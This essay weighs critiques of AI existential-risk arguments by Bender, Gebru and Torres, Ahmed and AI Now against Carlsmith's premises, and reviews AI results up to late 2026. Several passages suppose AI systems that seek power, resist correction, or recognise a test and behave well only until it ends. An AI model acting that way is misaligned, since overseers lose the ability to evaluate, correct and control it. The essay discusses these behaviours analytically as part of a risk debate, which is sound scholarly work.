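Bender took the argument further with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. In a 2023 essay in Scientific American, they argued that the real threats from AI were wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and that its power to wipe out humanity was imaginary. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, groups people who fear that AI will destroy the world with people who promise that it will save it, because both expect machines with minds of their own. Because Hanna works for DAIR, the book is more closely tied to the foundations than the 2021 paper was, but its account of language models is the one Bender and Koller gave in 2020.

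In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) explains how she thinks the con works. To make sense of what someone says, people have to imagine what the speaker knows and is trying to convey, and they do this by reflex even when a machine produced the words. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules to turn a user's statements back into questions. His secretary knew it was a program and still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Bender accepts that today's chatbots are more complex, but holds that at a fundamental level they too only manipulate linguistic form.

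She adds that companies sell chatbots, chess programs and programs that predict protein shapes all as "AI", which makes separate, purpose-built systems look like one flexible intelligence. This is a useful warning for anyone who hears that "AI" has made a discovery and assumes that a chatbot made it. But it doesn't weaken Carlsmith's version of the AI risk argument much, because he defines his systems by what they can do.

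### Whether a dangerous system has to understand

If Bender and Koller are right that a language model never grasps the meaning of a word, this makes dangerous capability less likely only if the capability requires understanding. A chess program can beat the world champion without knowing what a king is or that it is playing a game. The argument for AI risk requires only that a system make plans that work, using an internal record of the world that is accurate enough for the purpose. That record need only be a "model" in the sense that a chess program has a model of the board.

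The 2021 paper contains good examples of harm without understanding. Bender and colleagues described a study in which GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote convincing text in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, which extremists could use to make recruits feel that many people agreed with them. They also recounted how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software, which understood neither phrase, turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. These harms are far smaller than a catastrophe. Both depend on people believing what a machine wrote, but so does much of the persuasion and fraud that the systems Carlsmith describes might use.

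Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, told Reuters that AI could make existential challenges such as climate change worse without reaching human-level intelligence. This risk doesn't depend on any of Carlsmith's premises, so proving that machines will never understand anything would not rule it out.

Lack of understanding could even support his third premise, that it will be hard to build capable systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. A system that is very good at reaching targets but doesn't understand what people meant by them is close to what many AI safety researchers fear.

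Still, in 2021 it was reasonable to treat a system's lack of understanding as evidence that its abilities were limited. A system that passes a reading test by picking up accidental cues will probably fail at a new task that lacks them. This evidence loses most of its value once people can watch systems attempt new tasks, just as an employer has little use for a worker's school grades after watching her do the job for five years.

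Bender answers this briefly in a footnote. She argues that people infer "capabilities" from a system's scores on a limited set of test questions, and that these claims are unsupported without a theory of why the system produces the right outputs. The model may instead be repeatedly producing likely next words, which the people testing it interpret as reasoning. If so, nobody has seen the effective behavior that the AI risk argument depends on, only text that they found impressive. People can test this technical objection. If it is correct, the apparent ability should disappear when no human reader is there to supply the meaning.

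In May, Fortune (2023) reported Gebru's view that the idea of language models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". She is right that the builders remain responsible, but their responsibility is no reason to think the models are safe.

### The record by late 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test of Bender's explanation, because a computer can check a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard for many optimization problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that the release included a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. Fluent prose won over Weizenbaum's secretary, but it has no effect on Lean's check. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who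 had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction, so the system did not simply rearrange old material.

In the same month, an internal Claude model found the core of a surprisingly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, without human input (Anthropic, 2026, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*). The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had assumed in their work.

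Software is another domain where the result has to work. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Claude had an engineer supervising it and an existing program to follow. Even so, a computer runs code as written, whereas a human reader may assume a mind produced a text and supply meaning that is missing from it.

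The ARC-AGI tests are closer to the octopus's problem with the bear, since their designers try to set puzzles that a system can't have seen before. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its game-like environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard one. That gap gives some support to Bender's warning about reading too much into a single score, but even the lower score is far above what the leading models achieved in March.

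These results refute three of the critics' claims. The first is that language models only stitch together sequences they have already seen, if this is supposed to limit what they can produce. The second is the prediction in the octopus story that a system which learned from text will fail when a problem is new and the answer has to work. The third is Bender's claim that talk of capabilities rests only on finite benchmarks and the generosity of human readers. That is now false for mathematics and programming, though it may still be true of, say, a chatbot's apparent wisdom about someone's marriage. (Bender dated her article January 2026, so she had not seen any of these results.)

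A defender of the octopus argument could reply that it no longer applies to these systems. Bender and Koller gave a second example, in which a model sees a vast number of Java programs but never sees what they do when run, and they thought it would be unfair to ask such a model to execute one. Developers now let models run code, see the results and learn from success and failure, which is the kind of connection to something outside the text that Bender and Koller said was missing. This reply may well save their claim about learning from form alone, but it also makes the claim irrelevant to Carlsmith's first premise, which is about any system people manage to build, by any method.

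The results do not refute Bender and colleagues' claim about meaning. If understanding a sentence requires recognizing what a speaker intends to communicate, then a correct proof is not evidence that the model that wrote it understands English. People also still imagine minds behind fluent text. The results have no bearing on the prejudices in training data, the working conditions of the people who label it, the environmental cost of training, or who should be accountable when a system causes harm. Bender and colleagues raised prejudice, environmental cost and accountability without assuming that the models would stay weak, and some of these problems become more pressing as more people rely on the models.

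The record mostly concerns the first premise of the AI risk argument. Models now outperform the best humans at some scientific research, one of the abilities on Carlsmith's list, so calling them stochastic parrots is no longer a good reason to doubt that very capable systems are possible. The record is much weaker evidence about the later premises, because a system can settle a famous conjecture without wanting anything once the proof is finished. A critic could accept every result above and still think that such systems will remain tools. That critic would need to explain why a system that can plan for days at a time will not resist correction or gather power, and neither the 2021 paper nor the 2023 statement contains such an explanation.

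## The 2024 First Monday papers on the ideology and culture of AI safety

In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" but did not explain where it came from or what it had to do with building AI. Gebru addressed both questions a year later with Émile Torres, a philosopher who had spent ten years in the movement they now criticize, much of that time working on AI safety. Their paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal *First Monday*.

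The issue's editors were Jenna Burrell, an affiliate of Data & Society, and Jacob Metcalf, who directed a program there. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argued that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Burrell's paper was about automated decisions that take away people's control over their lives. Metcalf co-wrote one on how communities could help design systems that companies build for the whole world.

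Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed both editors and two of the authors that May. Burrell said that after a conference rejected her paper, she asked colleagues whether they also had work about power that nobody would publish. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the AI community, or too ready to generalize about people. He took this as pressure not to criticize the powerful. He may be right, but overgeneralizing is also a common criticism of arguments, and a critic of the TESCREAL idea later made it in print.

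The authors then reviewed one another's papers. Sympathetic reviewers can greatly improve a paper, but they are less likely to notice when its argument skips a step they all take for granted.

### Seven ideologies

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements and beliefs. The dates and names below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper.

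| Ideology | Central idea | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to turn themselves into "posthumans" with longer lives and greater minds | Julian Huxley, 1957; a movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, given free markets and technology | Max More and Tom Morrow, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon cause an abrupt break in history | The word dates from 1991; Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous in 2005 |
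| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans and conscious machines should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; many members conclude that AI is what matters most | Eliezer Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill and Toby Ord, 2011 |
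| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Philosophers at Oxford, late 2010s |

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres drew their evidence in *The TESCREAL Bundle* from the writings of leading figures in the pursuit of AGI, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and historians' work on eugenics and transhumanism.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* gives their thesis: the values behind much of the push for AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". The argument for it has roughly these steps:

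1. Eugenicists, starting with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the human "stock" by controlling who had children. They were preoccupied with intelligence.
2. Transhumanism came out of eugenics. Huxley, who named it, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.
3. The other six ideologies are closely tied to transhumanism. They share many of its members and funders, its expectation of either paradise or doom, and the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes.
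4. Followers of these ideologies founded and funded the leading organizations that are trying to build AGI.
5. So ideals inherited from eugenics drive the race to build AGI.
6. The race already does harm. It exploits workers, uses up resources and produces systems that nobody can test properly, while companies avoid blame by presenting themselves as humanity's protectors.
7. So researchers should give up on AGI and build systems with well-defined purposes.

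Apart from the point about testing in step 6, the objections are about origins and politics. None of the steps gives a reason to think that AGI is impossible or that people could control it.

Step 4 even supports part of the AI risk argument. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is only half the explanation for what AI companies do, maybe less, because their founders thought superintelligence would be the pivotal event in human history. If so, some people would try to build very capable AI even at a loss. Carlsmith's second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, then seems more plausible than it would if money were the only motive.

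In an earlier article, Torres wrote that if advanced technology keeps developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres has also supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

### How well the history holds up

Good documentary evidence supports the second and fourth steps. Huxley's presidency and many of the investments are on record. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's money for DeepMind after attending the institute's 2010 summit. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, and $500 million of that came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, Globaia reports. Bankman-Fried was then the best-known donor to effective altruism.

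The claim about discriminatory attitudes is harder to establish. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres call them "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community. The evidence includes messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and support for Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with a normal IQ of 100. This ugly material shows that some influential people held such views or were comfortable around them. But quotations from prominent people can't show how common the views are among the thousands who now work on AI safety. Gebru and Torres did not conduct a survey, which might have shown this.

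The fullest published reply is *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by the writer Ozy Brennan. Brennan thinks the label is useful for one purpose, which is showing confused outsiders the assumptions that people who share them often don't notice. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the outsider to a medieval peasant hearing about American politics, who would notice beliefs that Republicans and Democrats share, such as that citizens should choose their leaders by voting.

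Brennan complains that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed, as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts the others. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. This is a fair criticism of Torres's popular articles, Brennan's main target, but it applies less to the First Monday paper. Gebru and Torres say there that many people working on AGI don't hold these beliefs or don't know how close they are to them. They claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI, which could be true even if only a few dozen founders and donors believed in them.

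The fifth step is the weakest, because the ambition to build thinking machines is older than most of the bundle. The 1955 proposal that launched the field of AI already aimed at machines that would perform "the most advanced human thought activities", two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism. Fear of such machines also has early sources. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines became more efficient, the catastrophe of their "dominance" would come nearer. Wang traces today's AI safety culture to both transhumanism and cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Wiener founded.

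Gebru and Torres can answer that the early ambition faded. After AI researchers failed to deliver on their promises, many avoided even the term "artificial intelligence" for decades. Transhumanists helped revive the larger goal. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term "AGI". This account of the revival is plausible, but the 1955 proposal is a reason to doubt Torres's much stronger claim to Hendrix that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now." Someone else might well have taken up the old goal once computers were fast enough.

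### When the origin of a belief matters

Even if the whole history is correct, concluding from it that AI poses no existential risk would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. Galton, for example, introduced the statistical measure of correlation while studying heredity. Researchers now use correlation to detect racial bias in algorithms, and Galton's motives don't make their results wrong.

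Gebru and Torres don't explicitly draw that conclusion, but *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some people in AI ethics think the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research. Tracing the research's ideological origins isn't enough to show that it lacks intellectual legitimacy.

Where a claim came from matters to whether we should believe it when we take it on trust. Many people who worry about AI have never worked through the argument and rely on experts or company founders, so they should want to know what those experts and founders believed before looking at any evidence.

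The other situation is when the origin would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but reading it gives no information about the temperature, and a community's opinion can be uninformative in the same way. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then learns that a group is convinced it will happen. If the group had an 80% chance of becoming convinced if the danger was real and a 20% chance if it was not, the reader's estimate should rise to about 31%. If the group's ideology gave it an 80% chance of becoming convinced either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. It shouldn't fall below 10%, because a belief that was equally likely either way isn't evidence against the danger either.

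Brennan's example suggests that TESCREAL ideology alone does not produce fear of AI, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen share most of the worldview and reach opposite conclusions about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter, came to worry because the technology sped up unexpectedly. The ideology better explains why Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree that very capable AI is coming and will change everything. Anyone who accepted Carlsmith's first premise only because everyone in Silicon Valley seemed to believe it should therefore have become less sure after reading Gebru and Torres. But the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report were not recruited from this movement, and they rated that premise as more likely than he did. By late 2026, people can also judge the premise largely from what AI systems have done.

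The moral half of the charge is stronger. An AI company that promises a system in line with "human values" has to decide which humans it means, so its founders' attitudes matter directly. Torres told Hendrix that white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley had drawn up nearly the whole TESCREAL vision, with almost no reference to what Indigenous communities, Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want from the future. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the point to the companies' safety policies, which state the conditions under which a company must act. It argues that harms to Black people are "architecturally absent" from these policies. This political objection would remain even if the AI risk argument were sound, because a perfectly obedient AI would do little for people its owners ignore.

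### Systems without a defined purpose

The paper also contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. Engineers test a product against a description of what it should do, who will use it and under what conditions, and what counts as a failure. Gebru and Torres argue that AGI has no such description, because its builders say it will do any task in any circumstances and don't agree on a definition. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by "economically valuable work", while Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term, compares it with the mind of an educated person. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can show such a system is safe, because nobody can design the right tests for it.

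Suppose a hospital tests tumor-detection software on 3,000 chest scans, chosen at random from the kind its radiologists see, and finds no errors. By a standard statistical rule, the hospital can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 divided by 3,000, or one in a thousand. The calculation works only because the hospital knows which scans to sample from. There is no agreed collection of tasks to sample for a system that will also give legal advice, write software and comfort lonely people, and reading 3,000 scans without error would not show how reliable its legal advice is.

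Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarize academic papers, solve math problems and more. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

The argument is good, but it doesn't fully support its conclusion. People manage other things that have no fixed purpose. Employers can't test new employees for every situation either, so they supervise them and limit their authority. A hospital could test a general AI model on scans and use it only for those. Testers can also look for particular dangers, such as help with making a weapon, without listing everything the system is for. The argument mainly counts against releasing a general system for every use at once based on a few tests, which is still a serious criticism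 of how AI companies behave.

Many AI safety researchers could accept all of this. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio wrote in *Science* that rules for AI should address "the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested". Researchers who fear loss of control usually add that a capable system that recognizes a test might behave well until the test is over. Gebru and Torres think testing fails because nobody has said what the system is for, while their opponents think it fails because the system may be deceptive.

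The paper's one engineering argument, that general systems can't be tested properly, strengthens the AI risk argument instead of answering it. Carlsmith's reasons for optimism included the hope that testing would catch many failures before deployment. If the paper is right, that hope is weaker, and his third and fourth premises, about the difficulty of building safe systems and the damage unsafe ones would do, become more likely.

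The disagreement is about the remedy. Gebru and Torres want narrow systems, while Nick Bostrom, who expected doom from a misaligned AGI, concluded that people should build an aligned one. If everyone followed Gebru and Torres's advice, nobody would build the capable planning systems that Carlsmith describes, and his argument would fail at its second premise. But this is only a recommendation, and the race they describe, with billions of dollars behind it, is a reason to doubt that the companies will follow it.

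### The culture of AI safety

The other First Monday paper closely related to existential risk is about how a community sustains its beliefs. Shazeda Ahmed, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, wanted to understand what would happen to AI safety when Bankman-Fried's money reached the field in 2022. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) lists the colleagues with whom she studied the field's culture and how alignment researchers work.

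Ahmed and her co-authors call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, in which the researchers observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They also examined its research. They found four practices that hold it together:

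- **Online community-building.** Web forums give newcomers a common vocabulary, and career advisers point them toward jobs. The career-advice arm of effective altruism puts AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its list.
- **Forecasting.** Members publish probabilities for when powerful AI will arrive and what it will do. An outsider can easily mistake such a number for a measurement.
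- **Research papers.** Members share and discuss papers on their own forums, so a paper can become influential there whether or not anyone outside has reviewed it.
- **Prize competitions.** Donors offer money for work on questions they choose, which can draw in people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds forums about the future of AI. She then takes a job building language models because she wants to reduce the risks, and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. She realizes only later that the community that influenced her major decisions is also influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments.

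Some people were less closely connected to effective altruism. Ahmed told Hendrix that Bankman-Fried's fund had paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors thought of the money as just another grant. Others wore effective altruist merchandise but told Ahmed that they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas.

*Epistemic Norms* warns that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, that a fairly small group has a large influence on policy, and that close networks can turn into a monoculture, where everyone makes the same mistake. As a remedy, it proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and document their claims so that outsiders can challenge them.

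This study is better evidence about why people believe in AI risk than the history of eugenics is, because it examines how people come to agree now. If ten forecasters learned about AI from the same forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their views independently. Readers impressed by how many people in AI safety expect disaster should take that into account.

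This is still far from showing that people in AI safety are wrong. Economists also have a shared vocabulary, a job market and prizes, and AI ethics has its own workshops, fellowships and donors. Ahmed and her co-authors deliberately left AI ethics out, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than the field that criticizes it. It is most useful to know how such a community treats people who find mistakes. To the AI safety community's credit, Open Philanthropy paid outside forecasters to review Carlsmith's report, and he published their much lower estimate of the risk.

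Other observers disagree about how insular AI safety is. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thought it too international and varied to dismiss as "an insular and exclusive bunch", since it includes law professors, biologists and people who build AI professionally. But Frazier credits much of the international reach to local chapters of effective altruism, so the community's spread across countries is weak evidence that its members reached their views independently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* takes a view closer to Ahmed's. It argues that researchers who worry about existential risk escaped some of academia's baggage, and perhaps lost some of its strengths, by building their own intellectual world outside the universities.

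Members of the community could respond to the paper when someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong. The post drew three comments. In one, a reader said the text was hard to get through and that they couldn't find the main point. In another, the person who had posted it explained that they hadn't written the paper. The third was about formatting, and none discussed the findings. This is consistent with a community that doesn't engage with outside criticism, but it is one thread, and many forum posts get no more attention.

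### The terms of the debate

Hendrix asked his guests whether another vision of the future could displace Silicon Valley's. Torres conceded that critics on the left may lack an equally compelling one. Metcalf and Burrell thought that asking for one was a mistake.

Metcalf called the TESCREAL vision "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong". He found its aim of leaving behind the Earth and the human body absurd and anti-human, and he rejected the logic by which any future short of this utopia counts as a disaster. He also thought the scenario lay far beyond what people can plan for or guide with policy. He expected a more mundane future for AI, limited by business practices and the needs of the market.

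Burrell said "We're not playing that game", and that she and her colleagues didn't want to debate on those terms. She saw no need to answer one grand vision with another, because computing has long been useful for particular problems in different fields. A tool that only diagnoses disease is also much easier to understand and control than one meant to answer every question.

Both refused to argue over competing utopias. It would be unfair to say they refused to discuss whether AI is dangerous, but nothing they said answers that question. Someone can find space colonies ridiculous and still wonder whether a company will lose control of a system it built to make money. Metcalf's forecast of a mundane future has some bearing on this, but Carlsmith expects the same business practices and market needs to create the incentives for building risky systems. Whether critics are entitled to leave the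 question there depends partly on what they are trying to achieve.

Metcalf and Torres also objected to how longtermists define their terms. Most people take "existential risk" to mean a risk that everyone dies, but longtermists use the term more broadly, and some would include a failure to become posthuman. They may also count posthuman descendants as "humanity", so our species could vanish without what they would call human extinction. Torres thinks policymakers should know this before they promise to prevent extinction.

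Metcalf went further and said that for these people "existential risk is humans continuing to exist". That is misleading because, as Torres had just said, they also count a misaligned AI killing everyone as an existential risk. The objection to definitions applies to Carlsmith's sixth premise, about how bad it would be for people to lose power permanently, but not to the first five.

Ahmed came closest to a technical objection. She argued that instructions for making biological weapons have been online since the internet began, and that someone would still have to make the weapon physically, so laws against AI that helps terrorists might prevent something that was never going to happen. This is a real reason to doubt one kind of catastrophe, but an AI system might coach a user through the practical steps as well as repeat instructions. Her objection also concerns people who misuse AI, whereas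 Carlsmith's argument is about systems that seek power themselves. Her larger point was that policymakers should spend their limited time on problems that already have testable solutions.

### Who paid

Ahmed also called for more openness about funding. When she presented her study at Princeton, the scholar Molly Crockett asked whether AI safety had a custom of disclosing its funding, as researchers do when the tobacco industry pays them. Ahmed replied that she and her colleagues had instead seen people on web forums advise one another to play down or not mention a project's connection with effective altruism. She thought more disclosure would help people see how some voices were crowding out others.

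The same standard applies to the special issue. Its front page on First Monday names the editors and the university library behind the journal but no funder. This is not unusual, since authors normally acknowledge grants in their own papers. Data & Society and DAIR both name Ford and MacArthur among their funders, so neither institute hides its funding sources in the way Ahmed described. The grants don't show that either foundation asked for a paper on eugenics or knew that one was coming.

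## The AI Now Institute on artificial general intelligence

While Burrell and Metcalf didn't want to debate visions of superintelligent machines, the AI Now Institute, a MacArthur grantee, gave the subject a chapter called "The AGI Mythology" in its June 2025 report *Artificial Power*. A few paragraphs are about whether AGI is near, and most of the rest is about who gains when people think it is.

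The report's main subject is corporate power. In the introduction, the AI Now Institute argues that the course the largest technology companies have set for AI will disenfranchise much of the public, devalue people's work and undermine their security. It says this is "true whether or not the technology even works well", so its case doesn't depend on AGI being far away. The report includes the chapter because the institute thinks the promise of AGI discourages people from objecting.

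### The case that AGI is not near

The authors give several reasons to doubt the companies' forecasts:

- In a 2025 survey, most AI researchers doubted that current methods would lead to AGI.
- Scholars such as Emily Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell think that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made.
- The tests that companies use to show progress consist of narrow questions with definite answers. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face complained that they reward an obedient student, not someone who challenges what they learned.
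- In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative that also promised general advances in AI, and it failed.

These technical objections vary in strength. The 1980s program is a single failure from a time when computers were far weaker. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 refute the claim that models can only remix, and they also go well beyond answering exam questions. The survey is the most substantial evidence in the chapter.

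The AI Now Institute writes that nobody agrees on what AGI is or when it might come, which makes the subject hard to argue about on its merits. It then turns to what it calls the "more urgent inquiry" of whom the focus on AGI serves.

If AGI is too vague to argue about, a survey on whether current methods will reach it is not much use to either side. One way to avoid this problem is to ask about particular abilities, as Carlsmith does, but AI Now doesn't try this. A later section covers the papers on definitions that the chapter cites.

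### Whom talk of AGI serves

The AI Now Institute's political argument begins with the money needed to build large AI models, which require enormous amounts of data and computing power that a handful of companies control. As long as AGI seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for more of both. The institute points out that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

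The promise of AGI also makes the problems AI causes now look temporary. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed worries about AI's energy use, arguing that people are bad at cooperating on climate change and AI has a better chance of solving it. The AI Now Institute complains that earlier sellers of technical fixes at least had to show how their product would solve the problem, whereas AGI is supposed to solve everything by means nobody can yet describe.

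If AGI is inevitable, and another company will build it if the first one doesn't, there seems little point in regulating, which gives governments an excuse for inaction. The AI Now Institute thinks the Biden and Trump administrations went further and helped American companies to win the race.

Finally, the institute argues that talk of AGI shifts authority from people who understand the work to people who understand the technology. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in schools. They have a harder time claiming expertise about a machine that will supposedly outperform everyone at everything. The institute mentions a paper in *Nature* that reported an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then criticized the paper for overlooking systematic errors.

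The claim about investment is the best supported. Fortune (2025) also reported that company leaders' predictions of AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware. There is some evidence that hype influences research too. The survey that AI Now cites included separate questions about AI's public image, and AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that 74% of the people who answered them agreed that hype drives the direction of AI research. This figure supports the political argument more directly than any forecast could, but AI Now's chapter doesn't use it.

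None of this makes the technical premises less likely to be true, and a government that helps its companies race is unlikely to stop them from deploying a dangerous system. AI Now also notes that power would become even more concentrated in the same few companies "if AGI ever were achieved", so by its own account it matters a good deal whether the companies are right about AGI.

### What the 2025 survey asked

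The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society. Its president at the time, Francesca Rossi of IBM, assembled 24 researchers to write a report on the future of the field, and the society surveyed its community to go with it. The chapter reports that 76% of survey respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, and that 84% called the neural network designs behind large models insufficient for it.

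According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded to the survey. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. About a fifth were students, so AI Now's description of them as "nearly five hundred AI researchers" is slightly overstated. The report's introduction gives no response rate.

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents the first figure as 76% of all 475 respondents. That is probably wrong, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on AI's public image and 31% those on embodied AI, such as robots. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the figure is 76% of about 150 to 260 people. Those people may have been more excited about AGI than other respondents, or more tired of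 hearing about it. AAAI warned about this kind of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI.

More importantly, AI Now's paraphrase of the second question leaves out the word "alone". Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that AAAI asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. The vast majority said no, which is presumably where the 84% comes from, and most thought the systems would also need a lot of symbolic AI, an older kind of program that follows explicit rules and logic. Someone who holds that view can still expect a machine that combines the two to match human intelligence. Some systems already combine them, as when a language model writes a proof and a conventional program checks it.

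The surveys did show doubt about existing methods, though. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI. That result is close to AAAI's even though the questions and respondents were different.

It is unclear how much weight the respondents' views deserve in late 2026, because AAAI's panel did its work between summer 2024 and spring 2025. One of its members, the computer scientist Henry Kautz, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimated the best systems, and that perceptions lagged a year or two behind the technology. If he was right, the respondents were partly judging models from 2023.

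The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports that 82% of the survey's respondents thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop, a result AI Now could have used. But 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms are in place.

### Other routes to dangerous AI

Even if the 76% were right and more data and computing power would never turn today's methods into AGI, researchers could still find new methods. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, but he was working on a different design that he hoped would. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) places him among the skeptics who expect particular innovations to lead to AGI. AAAI's own report found no intrinsic obstacle so far to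 building robots that perform as well as people or better.

Carlsmith's first premise covers any method anyone finds by 2070, so a critic has to doubt new methods as well as existing ones. As a rough illustration, suppose the survey result means a 24% chance that scaling works, although the share of people who think something unlikely isn't really a probability. If there is a 50% chance that some other method works by 2070 if scaling fails, the total is 24% plus half of 76%, or 62%, which is close to Carlsmith's 65%. To get down to about 32%, the critic would have to put the chance of a successful new method at only 10%, and the survey gives no reason to do so.

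AI systems may also help find the new methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research and so bring AGI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a possible answer, that current designs may be unable to invent their replacements. This claim is much stronger than the one AAAI's respondents endorsed.

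A dangerous system might not need to be AGI. METR defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, and says that weaker systems could pose the same kinds of severe risk to a lesser degree. A system could be very good at breaking into computers even if it is bad at other tasks, such as planning a wedding.

Doubts about scaling do somewhat weaken the case for short timelines. A reader who expected AGI by 2027 only because models kept growing should have become less confident after seeing the survey in 2025. Anyone who needs decades to work out how to control such systems would welcome the delay.

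### Whether warnings advertise AI

In the chapter, the AI Now Institute argues that people who warn of existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the AI industry. It says that their warnings, by describing AI as all-powerful, encourage more people to use it and strengthen the companies. The institute calls this a "Streisand effect", after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. It also argues that the warnings feed an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools away from China.

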